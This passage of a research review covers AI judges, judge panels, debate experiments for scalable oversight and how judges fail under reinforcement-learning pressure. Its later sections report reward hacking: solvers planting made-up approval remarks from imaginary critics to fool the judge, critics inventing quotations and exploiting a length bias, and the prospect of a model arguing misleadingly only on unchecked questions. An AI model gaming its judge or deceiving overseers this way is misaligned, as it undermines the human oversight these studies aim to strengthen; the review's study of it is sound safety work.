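A panel should have to beat its best single member on held-out items, which are labelled items not used to design the panel. The tester uses one set of labels to choose the members, the voting rule and the best single judge, and a second set to compare the panel with that judge. Only the items on which they differ affect the result. If they differ on 70 of 1,000 yes-or-no items, the panel has to be right on at least 43 of the 70 for a result that would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. That is a gain of 1.6 percentage points, so detecting a smaller improvement usually takes more items. If the reason for using a panel is that it is cheaper, as in the experiment by Verga and colleagues, the tester can instead require that it trail the best affordable judge by no more than a fixed margin.

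The tester should report the effective number of votes along with the number of judges and their accuracies. Kohli recommends caution if the effective number is less than half the number of judges, but that cut-off penalizes larger panels. With an average correlation of 0.391, a three-judge panel has 1.68 effective votes and passes, while a nine-judge panel has 2.18 and fails, although it contains more information. Kohli's simulated panels of ten people would also fail on two of the three datasets. It is more useful to calculate how many effective votes the next judge would add and decide whether that is worth the cost.

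Estimating the correlation takes more labels when judges make few mistakes. Kohli's estimate stabilized after about 200 to 300 items, but those judges were wrong about a third of the time. Two judges with an error rate of 5 percent would each make about ten errors on 200 items. φ is 0.37 if they share four of those errors and 0.58 if they share six.

When nobody will check a panel's unanimous verdicts, its accuracy on unanimous items is the most important figure. The tester can find these items without labels and then have people label a random sample of them. The required sample size is the same as for a single judge. Kohli's panel, with a 9.1 percent error rate on unanimous items, would have less than a 1 percent chance of judging 59 of them without an error. The tester should report unanimous acceptances and rejections separately, because if 90 percent of programs are correct, five judges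 that accept everything are unanimous every time and right 90 percent of the time.

All three measures need labels. Without labels, a tester can still put a lower limit on the judges' average error rate. If an average of 20 percent of the votes on yes-or-no items go against the majority, the average judge is wrong at least 20 percent of the time, because on each item either the minority or the larger majority is wrong. That may be enough to reject the judges, but a tester can't accept them just because they rarely disagree.

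### How far the results carry over

Most of the precise figures come from language inference, where the texts are short, there are few possible answers, and the correct label is often open to dispute. Checking a long program or a proof is a different kind of task, and Kohli says that correlations may differ for code review and open-ended text. The claim that nine judges are worth two votes therefore applies to the judges and items tested, and may not hold for others.

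Results from other tasks also support the broader finding that judges share errors. Kohli's panel had about two effective votes on RewardBench, where the correct answers don't depend on a poll. Every judge still leaned toward the first answer, though, which may have added to the correlation. The 32 judges of online comments had 1.68 effective votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of automated judge when scoring text against written criteria. We can't tell from its data whether the cause is shared training, overly literal reading, conventions that the criteria leave unstated or something else. The remedy depends on the cause, since clearer criteria could fix unstated conventions but not gaps in what all the models have learned.

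## Debate experiments on questions with known answers

Adding judges to a panel helps little when they all miss the same bugs. A debate instead gives the judge an argument about where a bug might be. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* as a way for people to supervise models more capable than themselves. Experimenters test it on questions whose answers they already know, to see whether the arguments lead the judge to the right verdict.

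### The standard design

The experimenter hides the correct answer from the judge and compares three conditions: the judge alone, the judge with a consultant, and the judge with two models that argue against each other. If the judge is no more accurate with debate than alone, the arguments don't help. If debate makes the judge more accurate than working alone but no more accurate than consultancy does, having a model argue the other side adds nothing.

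How debate compares with consultancy depends on who picks the consultant's answer. In many experiments the experimenter assigns it and picks the wrong one half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50 percent. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. If it chooses correctly 74 percent of the time, the same judge scores 74 percent.

Assigned answers can make debate look better than it would in ordinary use. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 and assigned the consultant's side. People were right 70 percent of the time after debate and 60 percent after consultancy. The paper's breakdown of the consultancy sessions implies that they were right 84 percent of the time when the consultant argued for the truth, but only 37 percent when it argued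 for a falsehood. If the consultant chose its own answers and was right 80 percent of the time, people would be right 75 percent of the time at those same rates, more often than after debate. Debate gives better results only if the consultant is right less than about 70 percent of the time.

A tester who wants to improve on an honest but fallible adviser should therefore compare debate with open consultancy. The 37 percent figure matters more to a tester worried about a deceptive adviser, because it measures how well people do when their only adviser argues for something false.

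### What hidden passages did to the early results

Many early experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer the questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) let only the debaters read the text, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same arrangement. Debates between strong models helped weaker AI judges, and human judges reached up to 88 percent accuracy.

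Hiding the text creates an unusual gap between debaters and judge, because a judge who cannot see the story learns a great deal from one accurate quotation. It is as if the judge of the scheduler couldn't read the code and had to rely on the lines the debaters chose to quote. Debate would help by bringing evidence to the judge, even if it did nothing to help the judge assess it.

Debate's advantage on QuALITY weakens when the judge can see the passage, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. This matters because someone checking a program can usually see the program. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Its gains over consultancy were smaller on these tasks, and it didn't consistently beat a judge who answered directly.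 The hidden-passage results are therefore good evidence for debate when one side holds documents that the judge lacks, but only weak evidence that it helps judges check work they can see.

### Five pairings on code and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues tested debate when the judge sees all the information. A stronger model, the proposer, answers a question. A second copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same answer without a critic.

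Unlike in most debates, no debater has to defend a position it considers wrong. The instructions for the programming problems describe a collaborative review in which the proposer and critic can both win, but the critic loses if it objects to a correct program.

The test used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, which have hidden test cases, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The next table shows how often each model solved the tasks alone and how many points higher the judge's macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy.

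| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

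The first three gains are statistically significant. The other two are not, and their 95 percent intervals exclude gains of more than 4 points.

Debate's gain over consultancy in the first row depends partly on the judge's instructions, which told it to distrust the proposer's defense and construct its own checks. When Elasky and colleagues removed these passages, the judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.77 with consultancy but only from 0.83 to 0.85 with debate, so the gain fell to 7.3 points. They consider the lower figure more robust. With that figure, debate's gains on the three pairings range from about 7 to 16 points.

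In all three successful pairings, judges accepted fewer wrong answers after debate than after consultancy and rejected hardly any more correct ones. The paper reports errors as a share of all verdicts, which allows an estimate of specificity, the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects. By this estimate, Qwen3.5-35B rejected about 39 percent of wrong programs after consultancy and 67 percent after debate. Gemini 3 Flash went from about 51 to 78 percent, and Opus 4.5 from about 30 to 53 percent. Accepting wrong answers is the more important kind of error when verdicts serve as rewards, because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce more of them. Even after debate, none of the three judges would meet the 0.80 specificity that the example criterion required of the scheduling judge.

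More computation alone doesn't explain the gain on code. Elasky and colleagues gave the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, a second consultant, which produced and defended a separate answer. The judge's macro-F1 rose by 2 points, well within sampling noise. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, a second consultant lowered macro-F1 by almost 6 points.

### What the critic adds

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the answer and that statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate on 94 to 99 percent of questions. The rebuttals made no measurable difference to macro-F1. Dropping them cuts the cost for the larger Qwen pairing from about 6 cents per problem to 2 cents, not counting the original answer. That is also cheaper than consultancy, at about 3.5 cents. (Rebuttals might still be useful in training, which this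 experiment didn't test.)

In a programming problem called "Construct a tree", a critic helped the judge catch a faulty program. The program has to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge traced the program on the sample inputs from the problem statement, found the outputs correct, and accepted it. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge rederived it, tried a small case that neither debater had traced, and found that the program gave the wrong output.

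In another debate, the same kind of help failed. A program printed 4 for the input 0 instead of 1. The critic named this input but misreported what the program would print. The gpt-oss-20B judge wrongly replied that the code had a special rule for 0 and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 99 percent.

Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic has to classify answers better than the judge does alone, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Claude Opus measured the second condition by reviewing transcripts and recording whether the judge had done any checking of its own. The next table shows the results for correct verdicts. The critic's lead over the judge, in points of macro-F1, is calculated from the error rates in the paper.

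| Debater and judge | Critic's lead over the judge alone | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +20 | 99% | 98% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +16 | 88% | 91% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | +12 | 100% | 100% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | +1 | 67% | 53% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | −6 | 82% | 31% | +1.4 |

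Both conditions held in the first three pairings and failed in the last two. The gpt-oss judge checked far less when it had a critic to rely on, even though that critic was worse at the task. No person has yet verified the reviewer's ratings, but the fall from 82 to 31 percent is too large for borderline cases to explain.

### The critic-judge check as a pass criterion

Elasky and colleagues suggest measuring these conditions on a small labelled sample before using debate, and using it only where the critic has an advantage. This is a sensible candidate for a pass criterion, but it rests on five pairings, and they call it a hypothesis. A characteristic unrelated to debate's success would still rank the three successful pairings above the other two by chance one time in ten. They also considered other explanations, such as how much better a model is at checking answers than at producing them,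 and considering several makes it more likely that one fits by chance. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, so general capability might explain the result.

A further experiment supports the first condition. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the judge's macro-F1 without any arguments rose from 0.66 to 0.80, which cut the critic's lead from 20 points to about 5. Debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14 points to 3. With the simpler instructions, that gain fell to 2 points and was no longer significant. A tester should therefore check whether switching to a better judge would achieve the same result as adding a critic.

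Copying the critic's answer is simpler than having a weaker judge decide after a debate, and it would have been about as accurate. In the larger Qwen pairing, the critic misjudged 10.7 percent of programs, and the judge misjudged 12.1 percent after the debate. On the puzzles, the judges did slightly better than their critics, with error rates of 8.3 against 9.1 percent for Gemini and 19.3 against 21.9 percent for Opus.

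The weaker judge is worth keeping because its users trust it more than they trust the critic. But the critics in this experiment had no incentive to mislead anyone, so it doesn't show how the judge would respond to critics that did. A tester can find out by scoring the judge separately on items where the critic is wrong, and by instructing some critics to argue for the wrong verdict.

A tester needs debate transcripts to measure whether the judge checks claims. With those transcripts and the labels, the tester can measure debate's gain directly instead of predicting it. The critic's lead is still useful as an easy first screen, since it requires only the critic's verdicts and the judge's own. Testers can also measure whether a judge checks claims on items that have no labels.

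A very small sample isn't enough to detect a modest gain. The 95 percent interval for the Opus gain ran from 6 to 26 points with 119 puzzles, while the interval for the larger Qwen pairing ran from 10.5 to 17.8 points with 976 programs.

The known answers also have to be right. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a popular set of Python tasks, judges seemed to accept 90 percent of wrong programs, compared with 30 percent when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faults in the benchmark. One task said that a range of dates included both ends, so January 1 to 10 should give ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that followed the description, and the judge accepted them, which counted as a mistake. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

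### People and AI models judging the same debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human and AI judges on the same material. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten technologies. The statements in one pair differ on whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each took three short turns to argue for its assigned statement. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

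The study collected 507 human judgments in five experiments, but its main result comes from 92 people who each judged one debate. Before the debate, 38 (41.3 percent) chose the true statement, and afterwards 53 (57.6 percent) did. Nineteen people corrected a mistake, and four abandoned a correct answer. If people had changed their minds at random, the group would still have improved somewhat because it started below 50 percent, but only 13 or 14 of the 23 changes would have been corrections.

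In the consultancy experiment, the accuracy of 80 other people fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. This doesn't establish that debate is better than consultancy, because the final accuracies are 9 points apart with a standard error of about 8, and the debate group had more room to improve, having started 10 points lower. The debate group's final accuracy of 57.6 percent, among 92 people, also isn't clearly better than tossing a coin. Rahman and colleagues provide firmer evidence on how debate compares with consultancy, with a 10-point difference based on 448 sessions of each kind.

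Debate also made people's confidence more informative. In Carro and colleagues' study, consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making people more accurate. After debate, people were right 61 percent of the time overall and 75 percent of the time when their confidence was at least 85, as it was in about 28 percent of judgments. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than the 0.25 someone would get by always answering "50 percent."

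The AI judges behaved differently.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Among the AI judges in the table, only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma-3-4B's fall were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's decline had a p-value of 0.068.

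The five large models were right 79 to 96 percent of the time after the debate, far more often than people, although the paper's title could suggest that people make better judges. The models had less to gain from debate because they had probably seen many of the facts in their training data, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge. The result is a warning that debate can lead a judge to abandon a correct answer it already had, but it is little evidence of how AI judges do on questions they can't answer.

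To give the judges something to learn, Carro and colleagues also assigned half of them a true general belief about the technology and half a false one, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy went from 91 to 93 percent with true beliefs and from 13 to 8 percent with false ones. Its instructions were to answer from the assigned perspective but to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough, so a judge that kept its false belief may have been following the first part. Other models were more responsive, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy rising from 50 to 60 percent.

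### Why AI judges with personas did better in the COVID-19 study

Rahman and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about AI judges. They recruited 68 people with either mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 to judge debates between GPT-4o debaters, whom the judges could question. Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. Rahman and colleagues then gave GPT-4o judges personas that matched the participants' age, education, politics and beliefs about the disease. These judges were right 78.5 percent of the time when the debaters were given the persona and 77.3 percent when they weren't. GPT-4o judges without a persona scored 69.8 percent, about the same as people.

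The difference between the studies probably has several causes, including the debaters' access to evidence. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters reference sources to cite, so the judge could learn something new from a debate. Carro and colleagues' debaters relied on the model's existing knowledge, much of which the large AI judges shared.

The assigned beliefs also constrained the judges differently. In the COVID-19 study, the persona judges held general beliefs, which leave most specific questions open. A judge who believes that masks work may still be unsure whether homemade cloth masks filter less than surgical ones, and only has to weigh the evidence to answer. In the technology study, a judge told that supersonic aircraft never existed can hardly accept that the government banned their flights, so it has to reject its instructions to get the answer right.

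GPT-4o's own knowledge may also account for part of the 78.5 percent. Rahman and colleagues compare AI judges after debate with AI judges after consultancy, which doesn't distinguish between what the model learned and what it already knew. The personas added nearly 9 points, which is odd because half of them held skeptical views. The longer instructions may have changed how GPT-4o reasoned, and an unrelated persona of the same length would be a useful control.

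Both studies are consistent with debate helping judges who lack evidence and are free to act on the debaters' arguments. Neither study ranks people and AI models as judges in general.

### Juries and group discussion

Carro and colleagues also tried several judges per debate. For the human judges, they formed 72 groups of three after the fact from participants who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent afterwards. When they weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the figures were 45.8 and 65.3 percent. Both gains are significant, and weighted voting had the highest final accuracy of any method in the human experiments. However, it beat a plain majority by only two groups out of 72, so the evidence for weighting votes is weaker than the evidence for voting.

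Debate did not significantly improve the AI judges' accuracy under any panel rule tested. The accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 50.5 percent before the debate to 53.8 percent after it with majority voting, and from 52.5 to 55.3 percent with weighted voting. Panels of seven did no better.

This was almost inevitable, because in half the panels most judges had been assigned a false belief, and these judges rarely gave up their beliefs. Like the work on correlated errors, the experiment shows that a vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the panel shares. It doesn't show that a panel of ordinary AI judges would gain nothing from reading a debate.

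In some conditions, the judges discussed the debate with each other before giving a final verdict. Discussion did not improve the accuracy of human judges, which was 63.0 percent after the debate and 62.2 percent after the discussion. The accuracy of panels of three identical AI judges fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent when they had to reach a consensus. Most of that loss came from panels in which the majority had been right at the start.

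The judges tended to switch to the majority's verdict whether or not it was right. In uniform panels of three that didn't need a consensus, judges who disagreed with the other two changed their verdict 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for judges in the majority. The next table shows how often judges in the minority switched when they were right and when they were wrong.

| Panel | Minority judge was right and gave way | Minority judge was wrong and corrected itself |
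|---|---|---|
| Three identical models | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven identical models | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Discussion worked better in the mixed panels. In mixed panels of seven, it raised the judges' accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. But these judges had been right 61.3 percent of the time before they read the debate, so half of this gain only recovered the accuracy they had lost after reading it. The effect of mixing models was clear only in the larger panels, and in panels of three it could be due to chance. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from mixing models.

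These results suggest that judges should vote without discussion by default. Anyone who adds a discussion should record each judge's verdict beforehand and require the vote after discussion to be more accurate on labelled items than the vote before it. The recorded verdicts also show whether correct minorities abandon their answer more often than wrong minorities correct theirs, which a comparison of averages can hide.

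### When the capability gap grows

Debate is supposed to work when the debaters are much more capable than the judge, so testers need to know how results change as the gap widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* with four games, including debate and the detection of hidden flaws in code. They measured the gap in Elo points, as in chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91 percent. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given gap, but success fell in every game as the supervised model grew stronger.

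Debate may also fail when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is too small. Carro and colleagues report that Kenton and colleagues found lower accuracy with debate both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when judge and debaters were the same model. Carro and colleagues' own results look similar, since Gemma-3-4B did much worse after debate and most of the large models changed little. But people, who presumably know least about these topics, improved, so the size of the gap can't be the whole explanation.

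How testers measure the gap between judge and debater also matters. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Flash's solve rate on the puzzles was 50 points below its debater's and it still benefited from debate, while Qwen3-4B trailed its debater by only 13 points and gained nothing. The benefit depended on whether the judge could check a specific objection, which a model may be able to do without being able to solve the puzzle.

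A pass criterion therefore has to specify the debater as well as the judge in its range of use. If a team upgrades the debater and keeps the judge, the gap between them widens and the old result may no longer hold. The team can estimate this risk in advance by testing the same judge with increasingly strong debaters. The judge's specificity is a better measure to track than debate's gain over consultancy, which can grow simply because consultancy is getting worse.

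### From answerable to unanswerable questions

Researchers develop debate to judge work that nobody can otherwise check, such as the scheduler with eight machines and several hundred jobs, or a research plan that may contain a hidden flaw. The usual experiments imitate this with questions that are too hard for the judge but that an expert can answer, an arrangement Cotra (2021) called sandwiching. A pass in these experiments carries over to questions that experts can't answer only if those questions are hard in the same way as the ones that were too hard for the judge.

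The test should therefore use questions on which the judge alone does little better than chance. In the technology study, AI judges with no assigned beliefs were right about 80 percent of the time before the debate. A judge like that can pass by remembering facts, which won't help with questions that nobody has answered. The judge should also see the debaters' source material during the test if it will see it in use.

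Wrong answers also have to contain something that the judge can check. A critic can name an input on which a faulty program fails, but a research plan may have no comparable weak point. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, critics objected to correct answers on 1 to 2 percent of puzzles but 3 to 11 percent of programs, probably because a made-up rule visibly conflicts with a puzzle's examples, while a mistaken trace of a program sounds plausible to a judge who doesn't run it. False objections to a research plan would be even harder to detect. Elasky and colleagues leave such tasks to future work and describe transfer to them as a hypothesis.

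The critic has to remain better than the judge at finding faults. Even on these answerable questions, critics missed about 22 to 53 percent of the wrong answers. They were copies of the model that wrote the answers, so they may share its blind spots, which could be more common on harder questions. A tester can check the critic in the same way as a judge's specificity, by starting with small scheduling problems and seeing whether the critic's advantage over the judge shrinks as the problems grow.

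Finally, the debaters have to argue as honestly when nobody can check the answer as when somebody can. None of the new experiments described here used debaters trained to win. A model trained to win might detect which questions come from a benchmark and give misleading arguments only on the others.

A team can keep collecting evidence after it starts to use debate. It can check whether the judge still works through the critic's claims, which requires no labels, and stop relying on the verdicts if it doesn't. When someone later answers an open question with a proof or an experiment, the team can also score the judge's verdict on that question, if it stored the verdict. These scores will probably be too optimistic, because easier questions tend to get answered first.

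## Judges and debates under training pressure

The debaters described so far had no practice at persuading their judge. Using a judge to train a model gives the model that practice. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a question several times, the judge scores each answer, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the model learns to get higher scores without doing the task better.

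### How training finds a judge's errors

Suppose a model attempts a hard scheduling problem 100 times. One program is correct, four are wrong but contain a convincing false proof in the comments, and 95 are plainly wrong. The judge accepts the first five and rejects the other 95. It has therefore rejected 95 of the 99 wrong programs, a specificity of 0.96. Training then makes accepted programs more likely and rejected ones less likely. If it favors all accepted programs equally, the model ends up writing four convincing wrong programs for every correct one. The unchanged judge accepts them all, so its specificity falls to 0.

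Retesting the judge on its original test set wouldn't reveal these errors, because they only show up in the model's new answers. A frozen judge, one the developer doesn't update, gives the same verdicts on the same items apart from random noise.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen3 model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The model judged its answers without a reference solution. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent. The judge's specificity fell from 0.35 to 0.09. When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed, so the judge's reward had caused the gap to widen.

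Accuracy was so low because Zhou had the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. In another setting, the model could reason and was 84 percent correct before training, and acceptance exceeded accuracy by only 9 points afterward. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that is usually right has less room to exploit its judge.

Zhou also found a remedy, which was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the model's. The judge then accepted about 1 percent of wrong answers, compared with 72 percent when the instructions only told it to recompute the solution. But this judge could solve about 93 percent of the problems that the model got wrong. The remedy helps much less on problems that the judge can't solve, which are the ones debate is meant for.

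A judge needs more than a good average score even to choose the best of several answers, which is a mild form of optimization. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example with four answers to one prompt. A perfect judge would pick an answer with a quality of 0.90, but a judge that gives all four the same top score picks at random and gets 0.74 on average. That judge's scores may still correlate well with quality across a dataset if it can tell easy prompts from hard ones.

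### Training with and without a critic

Researchers first trained debaters on reading questions with hidden passages. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, measured whether more skilled debaters led the judge to better verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, asked instead whether debate improves the answers that the trained model gives. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Kenton also led the 2024 study of untrained debaters.)

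In an experiment at Google DeepMind, a solver model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class worked on competition-style math problems. A smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was correct. The judge could solve about 66 percent of the problems. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers sampled the judge eight times for each solution and used the share of votes for "correct" as the reward.

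In the debate version, a critic read the solution and argued against it before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes favored the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model played both roles and learned from both. In these two versions, the researchers used an answer key only for measurement. In a third version, the answer key replaced the judge, to show what training could achieve with perfect verdicts.

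| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge who has read a critique | 74.74% |
| Answer key | 77.30% |

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the solver's accuracy declined after its peak. With a critic, MCC held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

The critic raised peak accuracy from 72.63 to 74.74 percent, a gain of 2.11 points, and the answer key raised it to 77.30 percent, a gain of 4.67 points. Debate therefore recovered about 45 percent (2.11 / 4.67) of the accuracy the solver lost by training on a judge's verdicts instead of the answer key. This figure is rough because the answer-key result comes from a single run. The 95 percent interval for that result extends about 1.5 points either way, so the share recovered could be anywhere from a third to two thirds on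 that basis alone. The three runs without a critic and the four with one also differed in their settings or random seeds.

The sustained accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because a developer can't find the peak without the answer key. However, Kenton and colleagues trained the debate version at a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so some of the judge's stability may reflect slower optimization. Slower optimization probably isn't the whole explanation, because the solver reached a higher peak with the critic and kept its accuracy after leveling off about 40 percent of the way through training. A solver trained alone at the lower rate would be a useful control.

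### What the solver and critic learned

Without a critic, the solver learned to add made-up remarks in which the judge or an imaginary critic approved its work. About 90 percent of solutions contained such remarks by 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 percent. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 to 500 words and became more superficial.

In one problem, nine letters arrive in numerical order during the day, and a secretary always types the top letter on the pile. She has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 arrives next and that she types it first, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. The correct answer is 704, because she may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after she has typed some of the others. The solution included imaginary comments that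 praised its logic, and the real judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

A trick like this works on any problem, while a mathematical method works only on some. This may be why rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from the answer key. Accuracy may also fall if the solver learns the trick on hard problems and then uses it on problems it could have solved.

When training included a critic, the solver didn't develop the same tricks. The critic learned to convince the judge by pointing out skipped steps and unjustified claims. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, but this usually didn't work. The default instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only for votes against the solver, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct.

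Kenton and colleagues also trained the solver with instructions to give convincing wrong answers. It eventually ignored the instructions and reached about the usual peak accuracy, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. The researchers didn't test whether debate would remove deception a model had learned in earlier training.

### Weak judges and long critiques

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Its MCC fell fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when the solver could also write a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, the solver became nearly as accurate under the weakened judge as it had under the normal judge with a critic. The rebuttal made no difference for the normal judge, much as Elasky and colleagues found with untrained debaters.

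The arguments got worse. Critics facing the weak judge invented quotations and emphasized false claims with capital letters, and solvers used the same tactics in their rebuttals. The exchange still seemed to draw the judge's attention back to the mathematics. With the rebuttal, the weak judge's MCC started lower than the normal judge's but declined at a similar rate, which suggests the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level.

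Debate also lets the critic exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favored longer text. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, prevented this. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, though the solver's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues consider judge hacking the default outcome of debate training unless something restricts the players.

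A 150-word limit may not give a critic enough room to explain why a ninety-line scheduler fails on one rare input.

### Why similar experiments gave different results

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver's accuracy rose but critics learned to win with spurious objections. That experiment used MATH, an easier set of problems that its model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had largely mastered before training. Wells and colleagues also limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments), probably to leave it room to improve.

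Critics have more incentive to raise spurious objections when problems are easy. If 90 percent of solutions are correct, a critic who objects only to wrong ones can win at most 10 percent of debates, and any further reward has to come from getting the judge to reject correct solutions. If 65 percent are correct, an honest critic can win up to 35 percent. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the Google DeepMind critics also overpowered their judge until they had a word limit.

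The solver can improve even while the judge gets worse. Suppose a judge starts by accepting 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, and spurious objections reduce these rates to 30 and 10 percent. If 70 percent of answers are correct, MCC falls from 0.61 to 0.21. Correct answers still earn three times the reward of wrong ones on average, so training continues to favor them. But anyone who used this judge to decide which programs to deploy would reject 70 percent of the correct ones.

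Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, approximated training by selecting among many answers without changing the model. The group chose 28 questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved between 5 and 60 percent of the time. For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, scored the debates. The researchers then calculated how accurate Sonnet would be if it submitted the best-scoring of up to 20 solutions.

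When the judge saw only the solutions, stronger selection lowered accuracy on programming problems but raised it by about 20 points on grid puzzles. Adding a critic removed the drop on programming problems. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming problems and grid puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs. Using the most persuasive critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference.

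| Experiment | Problems | Debater | Limit on the critic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Math, just under two thirds solved at the start | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | 50 to 150 words | Accuracy rose and the judge's MCC held up |
| Wells and colleagues | Math, mostly solved at the start | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reasoning restricted to 768 tokens | Accuracy rose but critics exploited the judge |
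| Arcadia Alignment | Code, puzzles and proofs, 5 to 60 percent solved | Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning off | One to three paragraphs | A critic helped, but optimizing it added little |

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that didn't learn alongside the solver gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. One explanation is that selection applies much less pressure than training, so an untrained critic may be good enough until the solver learns to get around it. A trick that appears in one answer in 1,000 has only a 1 percent chance of appearing among ten answers, but training can reward it the first time it appears and spread it to every question.

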